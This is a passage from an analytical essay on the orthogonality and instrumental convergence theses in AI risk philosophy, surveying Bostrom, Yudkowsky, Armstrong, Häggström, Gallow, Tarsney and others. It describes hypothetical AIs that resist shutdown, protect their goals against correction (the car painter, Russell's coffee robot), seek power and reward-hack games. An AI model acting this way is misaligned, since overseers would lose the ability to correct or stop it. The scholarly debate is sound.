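Hall thought Kant's universal law test was too vague to settle anything. He asked whether he could propose a universal law that everybody should put the needs of red-haired white males first. "Everybody should make paperclips" is just as universal, and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would want everyone to follow it. A Kantian will rightly object that such a law treats people as mere material. But a machine that does not already respect people needs a reason to care about that, and it is hard to see what mistake it has made about the world or its plans.

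The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit invented a character who makes Hume's view harder to accept. This man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he suffers like anyone else. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and most people agree. If it is, perhaps a passion for paperclips is irrational too, and a superintelligence would surely notice.

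Bostrom replied that he could leave open whether the man is irrational, since the man could still be intelligent in the sense of being good at prediction and planning. For example, he might be very good at getting dentists to see him on Tuesdays.

 

An optimist will say that reasoning is a single ability, and that a mind able to master calculus and logic would also see that the day of the week makes no difference to how much a pain matters. A follower of Hume will answer that the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays already knows every fact about Tuesdays, so he has nothing left to discover about them.

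The philosopher Steve Petersen tried to show, from weaker assumptions, that a superintelligence could be ethical. "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017) starts from the difficulty of writing down a complicated goal in advance. A superintelligence with such a goal would have to learn it, and so would have to reason about what its own goals are. Petersen thought it would see that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, so its reasoning could turn out to be ethical.

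This argument is most persuasive for a machine that starts with many vague and conflicting aims, as people do. Making those aims consistent might well lead it to take the aims of others into account. But the result depends on where it starts. Two minds can remove every contradiction from their goals and still end up with different goals, and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no contradictions to remove.

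### A mind without a self

In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, described a mind that reasons its way out of self-interest. He began with a weakness that he thought all human thinkers share. Anyone who can tell appearance from reality can wonder whether everything is an illusion. Descartes wondered this and found he could doubt everything except that he was thinking. Shanahan argued that people slide from there into believing in an inner self cut off from the world, which brings fear of death and philosophical puzzles that nobody can solve. This attachment to the self evolved because it helped our ancestors survive.

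An AI need not have a human sense of self. Shanahan adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell to imagine a society of minds that regularly split and merge, passing on their memories each time. Between these events, each mind lasts long enough to follow a train of thought. Such creatures could do science and worry about illusions, but Descartes' "I think" would not come naturally to them. They would be more likely to conclude only that "there is thought". Questions about personal survival would lose their importance, and so would the motives that go with them.

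Shanahan suggested that any AI whose way of thinking was truly superior to ours would have to take this path. It might then have no wish to reproduce or improve itself, in which case the explosive growth of machine intelligence would stop. He called this a possible "motivational defeater", the philosopher David Chalmers's term for a lack of motive that prevents something from happening.

He said that he was not making predictions, and he accepted that powerful and destructive AIs might never reach the enlightened state. He did not promise that an AI that did reach it would be kind, since a mind can lose its self-interest without gaining an interest in others.

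Another difficulty is that insight into the emptiness of the self would not remove the motive of the kind of AI that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The paperclip maker is not selfish, and it would melt itself down for wire if that produced more paperclips. Shanahan suggested, as a partial answer, that creative thought may require an integrated, conscious mind, and that such a mind can suffer and will want to be free of suffering. If he is right, a single-minded paperclip maker may be unable to become a superior thinker. But he offered this as a plausible claim about how minds work, and a machine could do a great deal of harm before anyone found out whether it was true.

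### When the right thing is bad for us

Even if all these doubts are mistaken, and a superintelligence discovers what is right and always does it, whether we should be pleased depends on what it discovers.

One long-standing view in ethics is that we should bring about as much happiness as possible, no matter whose it is. If ten billion people each enjoy 50 units of happiness, the total is 500 billion. If the same resources could instead support a trillion digital minds with 80 units each, the total would be 80,000 billion. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then replace us if this view is true and nothing else counts, but not if each person has a right to life. The claim that moral truths exist doesn't settle which of these views is correct.

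In 1997, Yudkowsky was ready to accept such a result. Hall thought it "the height of arrogance" to assume that we are the final word in goodness. He also wrote that people would be better off in a society that included morally superior machines. He said he could argue for this at length, but he did not do so in the essay.

Morality might also require less than we hope. Many people believe that nobody has a duty to spend most of their life helping strangers. If they are right, a superintelligence could leave us to suffer disease and war without doing anything wrong. The friendly top goal that Bostrom recommended in 2003 would require it to do more.

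## What did the orthogonality thesis add?

Bostrom named the idea the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal directions are at right angles, like north and east on a map, where how far north you are doesn't limit how far east you can be. Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent.

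The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also counts as an agent's own only if it affects the agent's decisions, and that takes processing power. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom thought these exceptions were minor. He added in a note that the thesis is only about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice.

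### What changed between 2003 and 2012

Much of the paper was familiar. It opens with a section on avoiding anthropomorphism, which quotes Yudkowsky on the monster and the torn dress. Bostrom's own example compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem vastly different to us, but you might not be able to tell which brain was whose. He thought an alien would be less strange than an AI, because it would have evolved and might care about food, injury and its offspring. The paperclip maker appears again, along with a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

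The orthogonality thesis was much broader than the earlier warnings. Bostrom's 2003 claim, that a superintelligence need not have human motives, is true if even one possible superintelligence has a nonhuman goal. The thesis says that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible. If a superintelligence could want only paperclips or postage stamps, the 2003 claim would be right but the thesis would be wrong.

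| | Bostrom in 2003 | Bostrom in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Which minds? | Superintelligences | Minds at more or less any level of intelligence |
| Which goals? | Examples: serving people, making paperclips | More or less any |
| What is intelligence? | Outperforming the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom | Skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends |
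| How do beliefs relate to motives? | No theory stated | Hume's view would help, but the thesis can do without it |
| When would an agent change its final goal? | Generally never | Rarely, with a list of exceptions |

The exceptions in the last row are new. For example, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others inspect its program so that they would trust it enough to trade with it. It might also delete a part of its goal that took up a lot of storage and would almost never affect a decision.

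Bostrom also denied that the thesis makes a superintelligence unpredictable. If its designers are competent, we can predict that it will pursue the goal they chose. If they copied a human brain, it may keep that person's motives. And some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, an idea he called instrumental convergence.

### Wet sponges and burnt sponges

The thesis is plausible because a mind's choices seem to depend on two separate things, what it predicts and what it wants. Yudkowsky had explained this eleven years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI*, using a sponge as an example.

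| What the mind wants | What it believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A wet sponge | Water makes sponges wet | Puts the sponge in water |
| A wet sponge | Fire makes sponges wet | Sets the sponge on fire |
| A burnt sponge | Water burns sponges | Puts the sponge in water |

Two of these minds put the sponge in water, although one wants it wet and the other wants it burnt. If all three minds learn what fire and water do, the two that want a wet sponge will use water and the one that wants a burnt sponge will use fire. They will then agree about how the world works but still want different things, and the difference will be easier to see from what they do.

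The same separation appears in Yudkowsky's arithmetic for subgoals. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A was worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. The 83 per cent is a prediction, and the 14.81 measures how much the agent wants A. The calculation is the same whether A is a cured patient or a box of paperclips. If new evidence raises the chance to 95 per cent, the event is worth 14.07 in either case. An agent that wanted equally strongly to prevent A would use the same 83 per cent prediction, value the event at −12.29 and try to stop it.

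An engineer who improves such a machine's predictions therefore makes it better at pursuing whatever goal it has. This idea, the core of the orthogonality thesis, was in print in 2001. But it applies most clearly to machines that keep predictions and goals separate. Yudkowsky warned that his diagrams resembled an AI's thoughts only as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind, and he thought human goals were far messier. The thesis needs further argument for minds whose beliefs and desires are not separate.

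### Why the definition matters

Bostrom deliberately wrote about intelligence rather than rationality, because philosophers disagree about whether a desire can be irrational in itself. Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. That example might have refuted the claim that any degree of rationality could go with any goal, but it isn't a problem for Bostrom's thesis, which is only about instrumental rationality.

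Bostrom also chose this definition because he wanted to predict what machines would do, and a machine that doesn't meet a philosopher's standard of rationality may still be very good at achieving its goals.

Defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals makes the thesis easier to defend, since such a skill sounds like it could serve any goal. But the definition alone doesn't make the thesis true. It would be false if, for example, nobody could become a great scientist without valuing knowledge for its own sake, because then no brilliant mind could care only about paperclips.

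Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence included general wisdom, which is hard to reconcile with a passion for making paperclips. In 2012 he avoided the difficulty by leaving wisdom out of his definition of intelligence. Critics later asked whether the machine that people fear is still intelligent in only this narrow sense. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. It defends the thesis by treating the two as separate, with intelligence pursuing a goal and wisdom governing the pursuit.

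### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the Eindhoven philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) reduced the case for AI risk to two premises: that a superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, a machine would escape our control because it had general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level. In the second, it could have any goal only if intelligence means instrumental rationality. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

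They illustrated this with a superintelligent player of the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose the player could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they also suppose it would never conclude that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon found this arbitrary, because they saw no reason why a machine that can look beyond the board would not also question its own goal.

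They compared a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But this example also supports their opponents, because the general drops only a subgoal. She can take a very wide view of the situation without questioning her final goal of winning the war.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He wrote that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal but would need some standard for judging it. That standard would be the goal it already has, so it would usually keep that goal, as Bostrom had argued in 2003.

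He also offered an explanation for why the Go player never seems to have certain thoughts, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. Intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs, so a more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim about promises is also false, and the machine is right not to believe it. If "better" means "morally better", the machine may agree with the claim and go on playing.

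This is a good answer, but Häggström admitted that it is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he was defending. The assumption would fail if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow such truths whatever its designers wanted. Häggström doubted that morality works this way but thought it imprudent to rule it out. He also described an intermediate possibility, in which a superintelligence's goal drifts until it settles at one of several resting points. Designers could not then give the machine any goal they liked, but they could try to start it near a good resting point.

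His argument also allows for exceptions. In one, the paperclip maker gives up its goal because a more powerful AI offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips for doing so and threatens to destroy it otherwise. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which he wrote with two co-authors, had already used such cases to distinguish two versions of the thesis. The stronger version is that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. The weaker version, which is compatible with such cases, is that nearly every combination is possible in at least one environment.

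Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggested that a better way to attack the thesis would be to show that a machine cannot acquire certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Dung thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, is evidence against this. Researchers can train a system to become very good at collecting almost any reward. Some video-game systems have learned to move in circles forever because that earned more points than playing properly. But these systems have narrow abilities, and Dung left open whether a machine could learn everything a superintelligence can do, whatever reward it was trained on.

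### Armstrong's defence

Bostrom had argued only briefly for the thesis, so his Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong wrote a longer defence, *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He began by conceding that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He defended the thesis only for highly intelligent agents, because anyone can make such an agent less intelligent.

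Armstrong started with agents that could exist in theory. Hutter's design AIXI, given unlimited computing power, would pursue almost any reward about as well as possible. Nobody could build it, so Armstrong imagined asking such an agent to design a smaller machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent succeeded, the smaller machine must be possible, but a critic would dispute that the agent would succeed.

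Armstrong therefore argued that the critic would have to believe there is some goal that no efficient machine could have, even if a whole society spent a million years and vast resources trying to build one. The critic would also have to believe that even a highly motivated society could not pursue that goal itself. This is hard to believe, because people can organize themselves to do almost anything. But that doesn't quite give Armstrong what he needed, because a society that makes paperclips under threat wants to be safe, and paperclips are only its subgoal.

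He argued that if we can build machines of about human ability at all, we can probably give them any goal that some human has had, and human goals range from saving lives to torture. To give a machine goals beyond these, he proposed building a threat into it, much as a gunman can make a hostage do almost anything. One part of the machine counts paperclips and punishes the rest whenever the count is too low. The machine as a whole then acts as though it wanted paperclips for their own sake. One difficulty is that the rest of the machine, if clever enough, might try to disable the part that punishes it.

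Armstrong thought the thesis was most vulnerable for superintelligences that people could actually build, because the building process might allow only some goals. He mainly opposed what he called convergence, the view that every superintelligence we design would end up with one of a few goals. He argued that designers who did not want this would do everything they could to prevent it. He also repeated an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

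His other argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. We could connect it to an ordinary machine built to make paperclips. The machine would use the Oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the action that produced the most paperclips. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maker. This works only if the Oracle answers honestly regardless of how its answers will be used. If every superintelligence came to care about morality, an Oracle might refuse to help or might lie.

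Armstrong became more cautious as he revised the paper. In the earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that we could build superintelligent AIs with more or less any goals. In the published version, he wrote that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what the goals could be. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* points out that this phrase could mean either that high intelligence rules out very few goals or that it makes no goal much more likely than another. The first can be true even if the second is false. For example, being tall rules out very few jobs, but it makes a career in professional basketball much more likely. Armstrong's arguments support the claim that high intelligence rules out few goals.

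A reader of the *General purpose intelligence* draft proposed the name "Upscalability thesis" for Armstrong's thesis. If an agent with some goal is possible, so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal. This wording makes the disagreement clearer, because most critics accept that a simple machine can have a silly goal but doubt that the goal would survive as the machine became more intelligent.

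### The weak and strong versions

Yudkowsky later distinguished two versions of the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article he wrote for the explanatory website Arbital. He imagined aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many, and we would still remember to grow food and do useful research. The weak version is that some possible agent would do the same because it wanted paperclips for their own sake. The strong version is that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective, and could be at least as good at making paperclips as we would be if we were paid.

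Neither version covers impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong version would be false if wanting paperclips for their own sake required a mental blind spot. For example, the agent might have to avoid noticing how pointless paperclips are, and this might make it worse at thinking about other things. An agent that made paperclips only because it was paid to would not have this handicap.

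The article concedes that the early argument from the huge number of possible minds is weak, since the same reasoning would show that some possible mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. So the thesis depends more on the claim that an odd goal, unlike bad arithmetic, does not make a mind less capable.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned that claim in the comments. Yudkowsky was 99 per cent confident in the thesis, and suggested that it would be true if a paperclip maker could think 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed that the paperclip maker would have to come ever closer to full efficiency, and he thought 99 per cent confidence was far too high. Even if half the efficiency was enough, he would call the thesis only "very likely". He suggested that systems whose only goal is to expand their own influence might have a basic advantage. If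 the thesis failed, he thought, human values were more likely than paperclips to be the goal that a powerful AI could not have, so its failure would not necessarily be good news.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published in April 2026, develops a similar objection. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maker is possible but denies that one would last. As the machine learned more physics, it would have to keep translating "paperclip", a rough human idea about bent wire, into its new picture of the world. Rivals that valued intelligence itself would not need to make this effort. The essay predicts that competition will favor those rivals, but does not claim that they will be kind to us.

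The disadvantage may be real, but the essay does not estimate its size. An engineer who learns quantum mechanics still knows what a paperclip is. A machine that won early might also have no rivals, though the essay argues that keeping control of everything would take great intelligence too. The essay names evidence that would count against its view, such as AI systems that keep their original goals while their understanding of the world changes greatly.

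Another recent critic, Morari (2026), rejects the thesis more completely. In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, he calls the paperclip maker a logical contradiction, arguing that an intelligence acting in the real world has to represent that world internally and therefore has to think ethically. A superintelligence would need a detailed picture of what people value, but it could have one without sharing those values, just as a chess player can understand that her opponent wants to win without wanting her opponent to win.

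*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they separate intelligence from values completely. In living things the two developed together, and what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is true but compatible with the orthogonality thesis. A paperclip maker's goal would also shape its knowledge, since it would learn a great deal about steel and very little about poetry. And as Yudkowsky argued in 2001, how evolution shaped animals is a poor guide to machines that did not evolve.

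*Emergent Morality in AI Weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* accepts that Hume's gap between facts and values may protect a machine's final goal, but argues that the gap does less to keep morality out of how the machine pursues that goal. If so, the thesis would still be true, but we could predict less about how the machine would treat people from its final goal alone.

### A precursor, or the same idea without the name?

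Häggström traced the thesis to Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he found it implicit, and credited Bostrom with first stating it formally in 2012. The sponge example shows that the main reason for the thesis is older than the chapter. But Yudkowsky later said that in 2001 he still expected a superintelligence would probably discover what was right and do it. He had explained how beliefs and goals can vary separately, but had not yet concluded that this would hold for the most intelligent minds.

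*Creating Friendly AI* can therefore fairly be called a precursor of the thesis. So can Bostrom's 2003 paper, which gives two examples of possible goals and makes no claim about the rest. Yudkowsky had given up his old expectation by the time he drafted his chapter in 2006, and it is more accurate to say that he already held the thesis before it had a name.

The warning does not depend on the full orthogonality thesis, which holds that a superintelligence can have almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains the thesis more weakly, as the claim that training a very intelligent AI does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. That is hardly stronger than Bostrom's 2003 claim that artificial intellects "need not" have humanlike motives, and it is enough to show that designers cannot rely on intelligence to make a machine benevolent.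 The broader claim matters more to people who want to build Friendly AI, because it implies that a superintelligence can have a benevolent final goal.

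## Does a mind without human drives mean safety or danger?

If a superintelligence can have almost any final goal, it can lack ambition, resentment and sympathy. Some people find this reassuring, because a machine with no desire for power has no reason to seize it. Others find it alarming, because far more possible goals leave people out than include them. Both groups accept Yudkowsky and Bostrom's warning against expecting human motives in a superintelligence.

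### No lust for power

Yudkowsky offered this reassurance in a short article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which appeared on Kurzweil's website that May. He thought an AI would have no "innate nature" for programmers to suppress, unlike the AIs in films and novels, which are forced to obey and cause trouble when the controls fail. Hostility "does not automatically pop up", so he saw no need for designers to pile up safeguards against it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he called the absence of human instincts one of the only reasons that Friendliness is possible.

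*What is Friendly AI?* also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that, because an AI won't resist, it is safe to give it any goals and leave it alone. An AI with no urge to rebel also has no urge to help unless somebody builds one in.

In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence. He wrote more generally in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is consistent with Bostrom's view. If intelligence doesn't supply goals, it doesn't supply a goal of conquest, and Pinker saw no reason why engineers would add one.

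Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the evolutionary version of the argument in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article for *Scientific American*. They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Like Yudkowsky, they traced the human wish for rank to our ancestors' life in groups, a history that machines don't share.

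The lack of human drives is a good argument against expecting a machine to want power for its own sake. But people often take power, or other people's land, without enjoying it. A government may flood a valley because it needs a reservoir, without hating the villagers who live there.

The argument also applies to our restraint, which evolution gave us along with our ambition. Most people who could get away with a cruel act don't commit it, partly because they would feel ashamed or sorry for the victim, or would prefer a quiet life. A machine without human drives would lack these reasons for restraint too. The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes a similar point in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. If we know nothing about what an agent wants, he writes, it is natural to suppose that a built-in dislike of seeking power is as likely as a built-in liking for it.

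### Subgoals that do the work of drives

The main reply to Pinker and LeCun is that a machine can seek power as a means to another goal. *Creating Friendly AI* already contained this idea. In it, Yudkowsky called staying on good terms with one's equals a "convergent subgoal", meaning one that minds with completely different final goals would all adopt.

Such an alliance lasts only while the AI needs us. After that, it might turn on us or "pension us off" with one per cent of the galaxy, which Yudkowsky called a decent payoff but less than we could have had.

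*What is Friendly AI?* describes a second convergent subgoal, protecting one's current goals, though it doesn't use that term. In its example, an AI in a car factory has the fixed final goal of painting cars green, and the factory decides that it wants red ones. Red cars are a bad result by the AI's current goal, so it resists the change, just as Bostrom's paperclip maker would. Yudkowsky thought an infant AI would have little success resisting, and that the problem was fairly easy to prevent. Programmers could build the AI to treat "paint cars green" as a guess about what people want, so that it would accept a correction as useful information.

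In his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro expected nearly any advanced AI to protect itself and its goals, improve itself and gather resources. The paper opens with a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers take special care, he wrote, it will resist shutdown, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. These actions would help it win more games, because it can't play while it is off and plays better with more computing power.

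Omohundro defined a "drive" as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner tug that a person may fight with willpower. He pointed out that hardly anyone has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet people with very different aims all do it because not doing it would get in the way of most of those aims.

Bostrom stated the idea in its usual form in 2012, as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals, because these would improve their chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list of intermediate goals resembles Omohundro's, with better technology added. He thought that keeping the same final goal could matter more to software than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when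 one copy ends if the other copies have the same final goal.

The best-known worked example comes from an argument on Facebook in October 2019. LeCun was defending his article, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked him to consider a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot can stop that person.

Suppose delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot and undelivered coffee is worth 0. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the person will switch the robot off, leaving that person alone is worth 0.95. Stopping them carries a 1 per cent risk of spilling the coffee, so it is worth 0.99. The robot therefore stops the person, and it needs no hatred, ambition or fear of death to do so.

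LeCun replied that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. Suppose the designers subtract 0.10 whenever the robot interferes with someone. Interfering is now worth 0.89, which is less than 0.95, so the robot leaves the person alone, and LeCun is right that a safeguard can work. But if the chance of a switch-off rises to 20 per cent, leaving the person alone is worth only 0.80, and the robot interferes again. The penalty has to be larger than anything the robot could gain, for every kind of interference it might think of. LeCun also expected engineers to add new safeguards whenever they noticed bad behavior. That works only as long as the machine lets them change its goal, which the car painter would not do.

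### Would a machine actually go after power?

Several philosophers have argued against instrumental convergence since 2024. Their most useful objection is that Bostrom's thesis conflates what would be useful to have with what would be sensible to pursue. Something can be useful to have but not sensible to pursue, because pursuing it takes resources and carries risks. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire would help him get many of the things he wants, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

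Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that showing power would be useful to machines falls far short of showing that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control, which the argument for catastrophe requires. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even someone who did rob banks might have no wish to rule the world.

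The objection is right about minds in general but weaker against the particular minds in the early warnings. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his other values, which the paperclip maker lacks. Gallow's billionaire loses years of his life to a career he dislikes, but a machine that wants only paperclips has no leisure to lose. If it seeks power, it gives up the paperclips it could have made meanwhile and risks failure. So how widely instrumental convergence applies depends on what final goals machines will have, although its defenders often present it as holding for any goals.

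Gallow tested that stronger version mathematically. He imagined an agent called Sia whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires, and asked what we could predict about her choices. If she has two options, her desires are equally likely to favor either one, so we can't predict which she will choose, even if the options are "stay on" and "switch yourself off".

When Sia has three or more options, she becomes more likely to choose some than others. The value of an option to her is the average of how much she likes its possible outcomes, weighted by their chances, and averages of many random numbers tend to fall near the middle. If our uncertainty about how much she likes any single outcome has a spread of 1, our uncertainty about an option has a spread equal to the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. That is 1 for an option with a certain outcome, 0.71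 for a fifty-fifty gamble, and 0.5 for an option with four equally likely outcomes. An option with a wider spread is more likely to be the best or the worst. In Gallow's illustration, Sia has a 38 per cent chance of choosing the option that leaves least to chance, and 33 and 29 per cent chances of choosing the others.

Gallow did find some convergence. Sia leans toward options that leave less to chance, toward keeping her desires, and toward options that give her more choices later. He found no lean toward survival, resources or better technology. A powerful new agent that stays alive may well leave more to chance than one that switches itself off. Many goals also give no reason to gather power. If Sia's only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the shop would delay the milk.

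He assumed that how much Sia likes one outcome gives no information about how much she likes any other. This is doubtful, because real desires for similar outcomes are related. A machine that values a world with a million paperclips will value one with 999,999 nearly as much. If an option leads to four outcomes that the machine values about equally, it behaves in this calculation like an option with one certain outcome. Leaving things to chance then matters much less than the result suggests.

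Tarsney gave a partial answer to both critics. He defined power as the range of results an agent can bring about. If the agent is destroyed, the only possible result is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it can get roughly the same result by doing nothing, and it can usually get others as well. Survival therefore never reduces its power and normally increases it. Much of his difference with Gallow comes from whether being dead and being alive but idle lead to the same outcome. Gallow allowed Sia to care about the difference.

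Tarsney also showed where the idea stops applying. In one example, an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a quarter, leaving the rest equally likely. Neither option is simply "more powerful", and different agents will disagree about which is better.

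| Agent | Strike out one outcome | Raise one outcome to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes nine outcomes, hates one | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: likes one outcome, hates nine | 0.11 | 0.25 |

To predict which option an agent will take, we need to know something about its goals. Tarsney concluded that instrumental convergence does little to help us predict what machines will do in a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't get everything they want and seeking power is risky. It is more useful for predicting what a machine with a real chance of near-absolute power will do, because the ability to bring about almost any result is attractive to an agent with almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried about that situation, since both imagined a first superintelligence with no rival. But the prediction depends on whether any machine will ever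 be in that position.

Two other papers question the foundations of the thesis. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin examines two accounts, one of which says that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, and finds that neither supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

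Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject one item on Bostrom's list, the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal will no longer achieve it, but by then the goal isn't the agent's, so the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has.

A critic quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the paper gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she decides not to press it, she makes her mistake then, because she still wants a blue wall and knows her decision will prevent it. The critic's argument seems right. A co-author of the paper agreed that keeping a goal is usually useful, and said that the paper contains no predictions about what an AI would do.

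Predicting whether a machine will protect its goal requires knowing how it compares futures. A machine that scores each future by its current goal will protect that goal, as the car painter does. Engineers could instead build a machine that scores each future by the goal it would have in that future. But a participant in the discussion pointed out that such a machine would have an incentive to switch immediately to the easiest goal available, which would make it useless. He also believed that nobody had yet found a satisfactory design for an AI that is indifferent to whether people change its goals or switch it off. If he was right, the repair that Yudkowsky expected in 2001 to take little effort has turned out to be hard.

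### A million possible goals

For both Thorstad and Tarsney, the danger depends on what final goals machines will have. The argument for alarm is that those goals will probably be alien, because friendly minds occupy only a small part of a very large space of possible minds.

The early texts mostly used the size of the space of possible minds only to rule out reasoning from human behavior to an AI's. In a later essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky called "What will AIs do?" a trick question, because the word "AI" covers about as much as a word for "everything that isn't a duck". His main moral was to "resist the temptation to generalize over all of mind design space". That rule ought to apply to gloomy generalizations too, because if the space is too varied for us to say what its members are like, we can't infer from its size what the next machine will be like.

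Suppose there are a million possible final goals, and ten of them would be acceptable to us. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of getting an acceptable one is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose engineers can build machines that have an acceptable goal 90 per cent of the time. There are still 999,990 unacceptable goals, but they share the remaining 10 per cent. If the chances are divided equally within each group, each unacceptable goal has a chance of about one in ten million, and each acceptable goal has a chance of 9 per cent.

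The equal-weights figure also depends on how finely we divide the goals. "Make paperclips" could be one goal, or ten goals for ten sizes of paperclip. If we split every unacceptable goal into ten like this, the figure falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in a million even though the machines haven't changed, so it is weak evidence about them.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals are logically possible for a superintelligence, not how likely each one is. In 2012, Bostrom gave three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would want, and two of them are reasons to expect some final goals more than others. Competent designers could give it the goals they intended, and a superintelligence made from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though he warned that copying or later improvements could corrupt them. The third ground, that many different final goals lead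 to the same subgoals, leaves the final goal open.

Bostrom made one remark about probability in the same 2012 paper, writing that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. The claim is relevant to probability because it concerns how hard different machines are to build, but he gave little support for it. By 2014, in his book *Superintelligence*, he was writing that we could see the outlines of an argument for fearing catastrophe as the "default outcome" of creating such a machine. This was a much stronger claim than his 2003 statement that artificial intellects "need not" share our motives.

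Readers often take more from the orthogonality thesis than Bostrom claimed. "Orthogonal" sounds like "uncorrelated", so they hear that a clever machine could have a strange goal, that there is a serious chance it will, and that it almost certainly will. When someone challenges the last claim, they may defend only the first, which hardly anyone denies, and then go on assuming the last. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario most associated with *Superintelligence*, wrote in 2022 that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's, which may be true but doesn't follow from the thesis.

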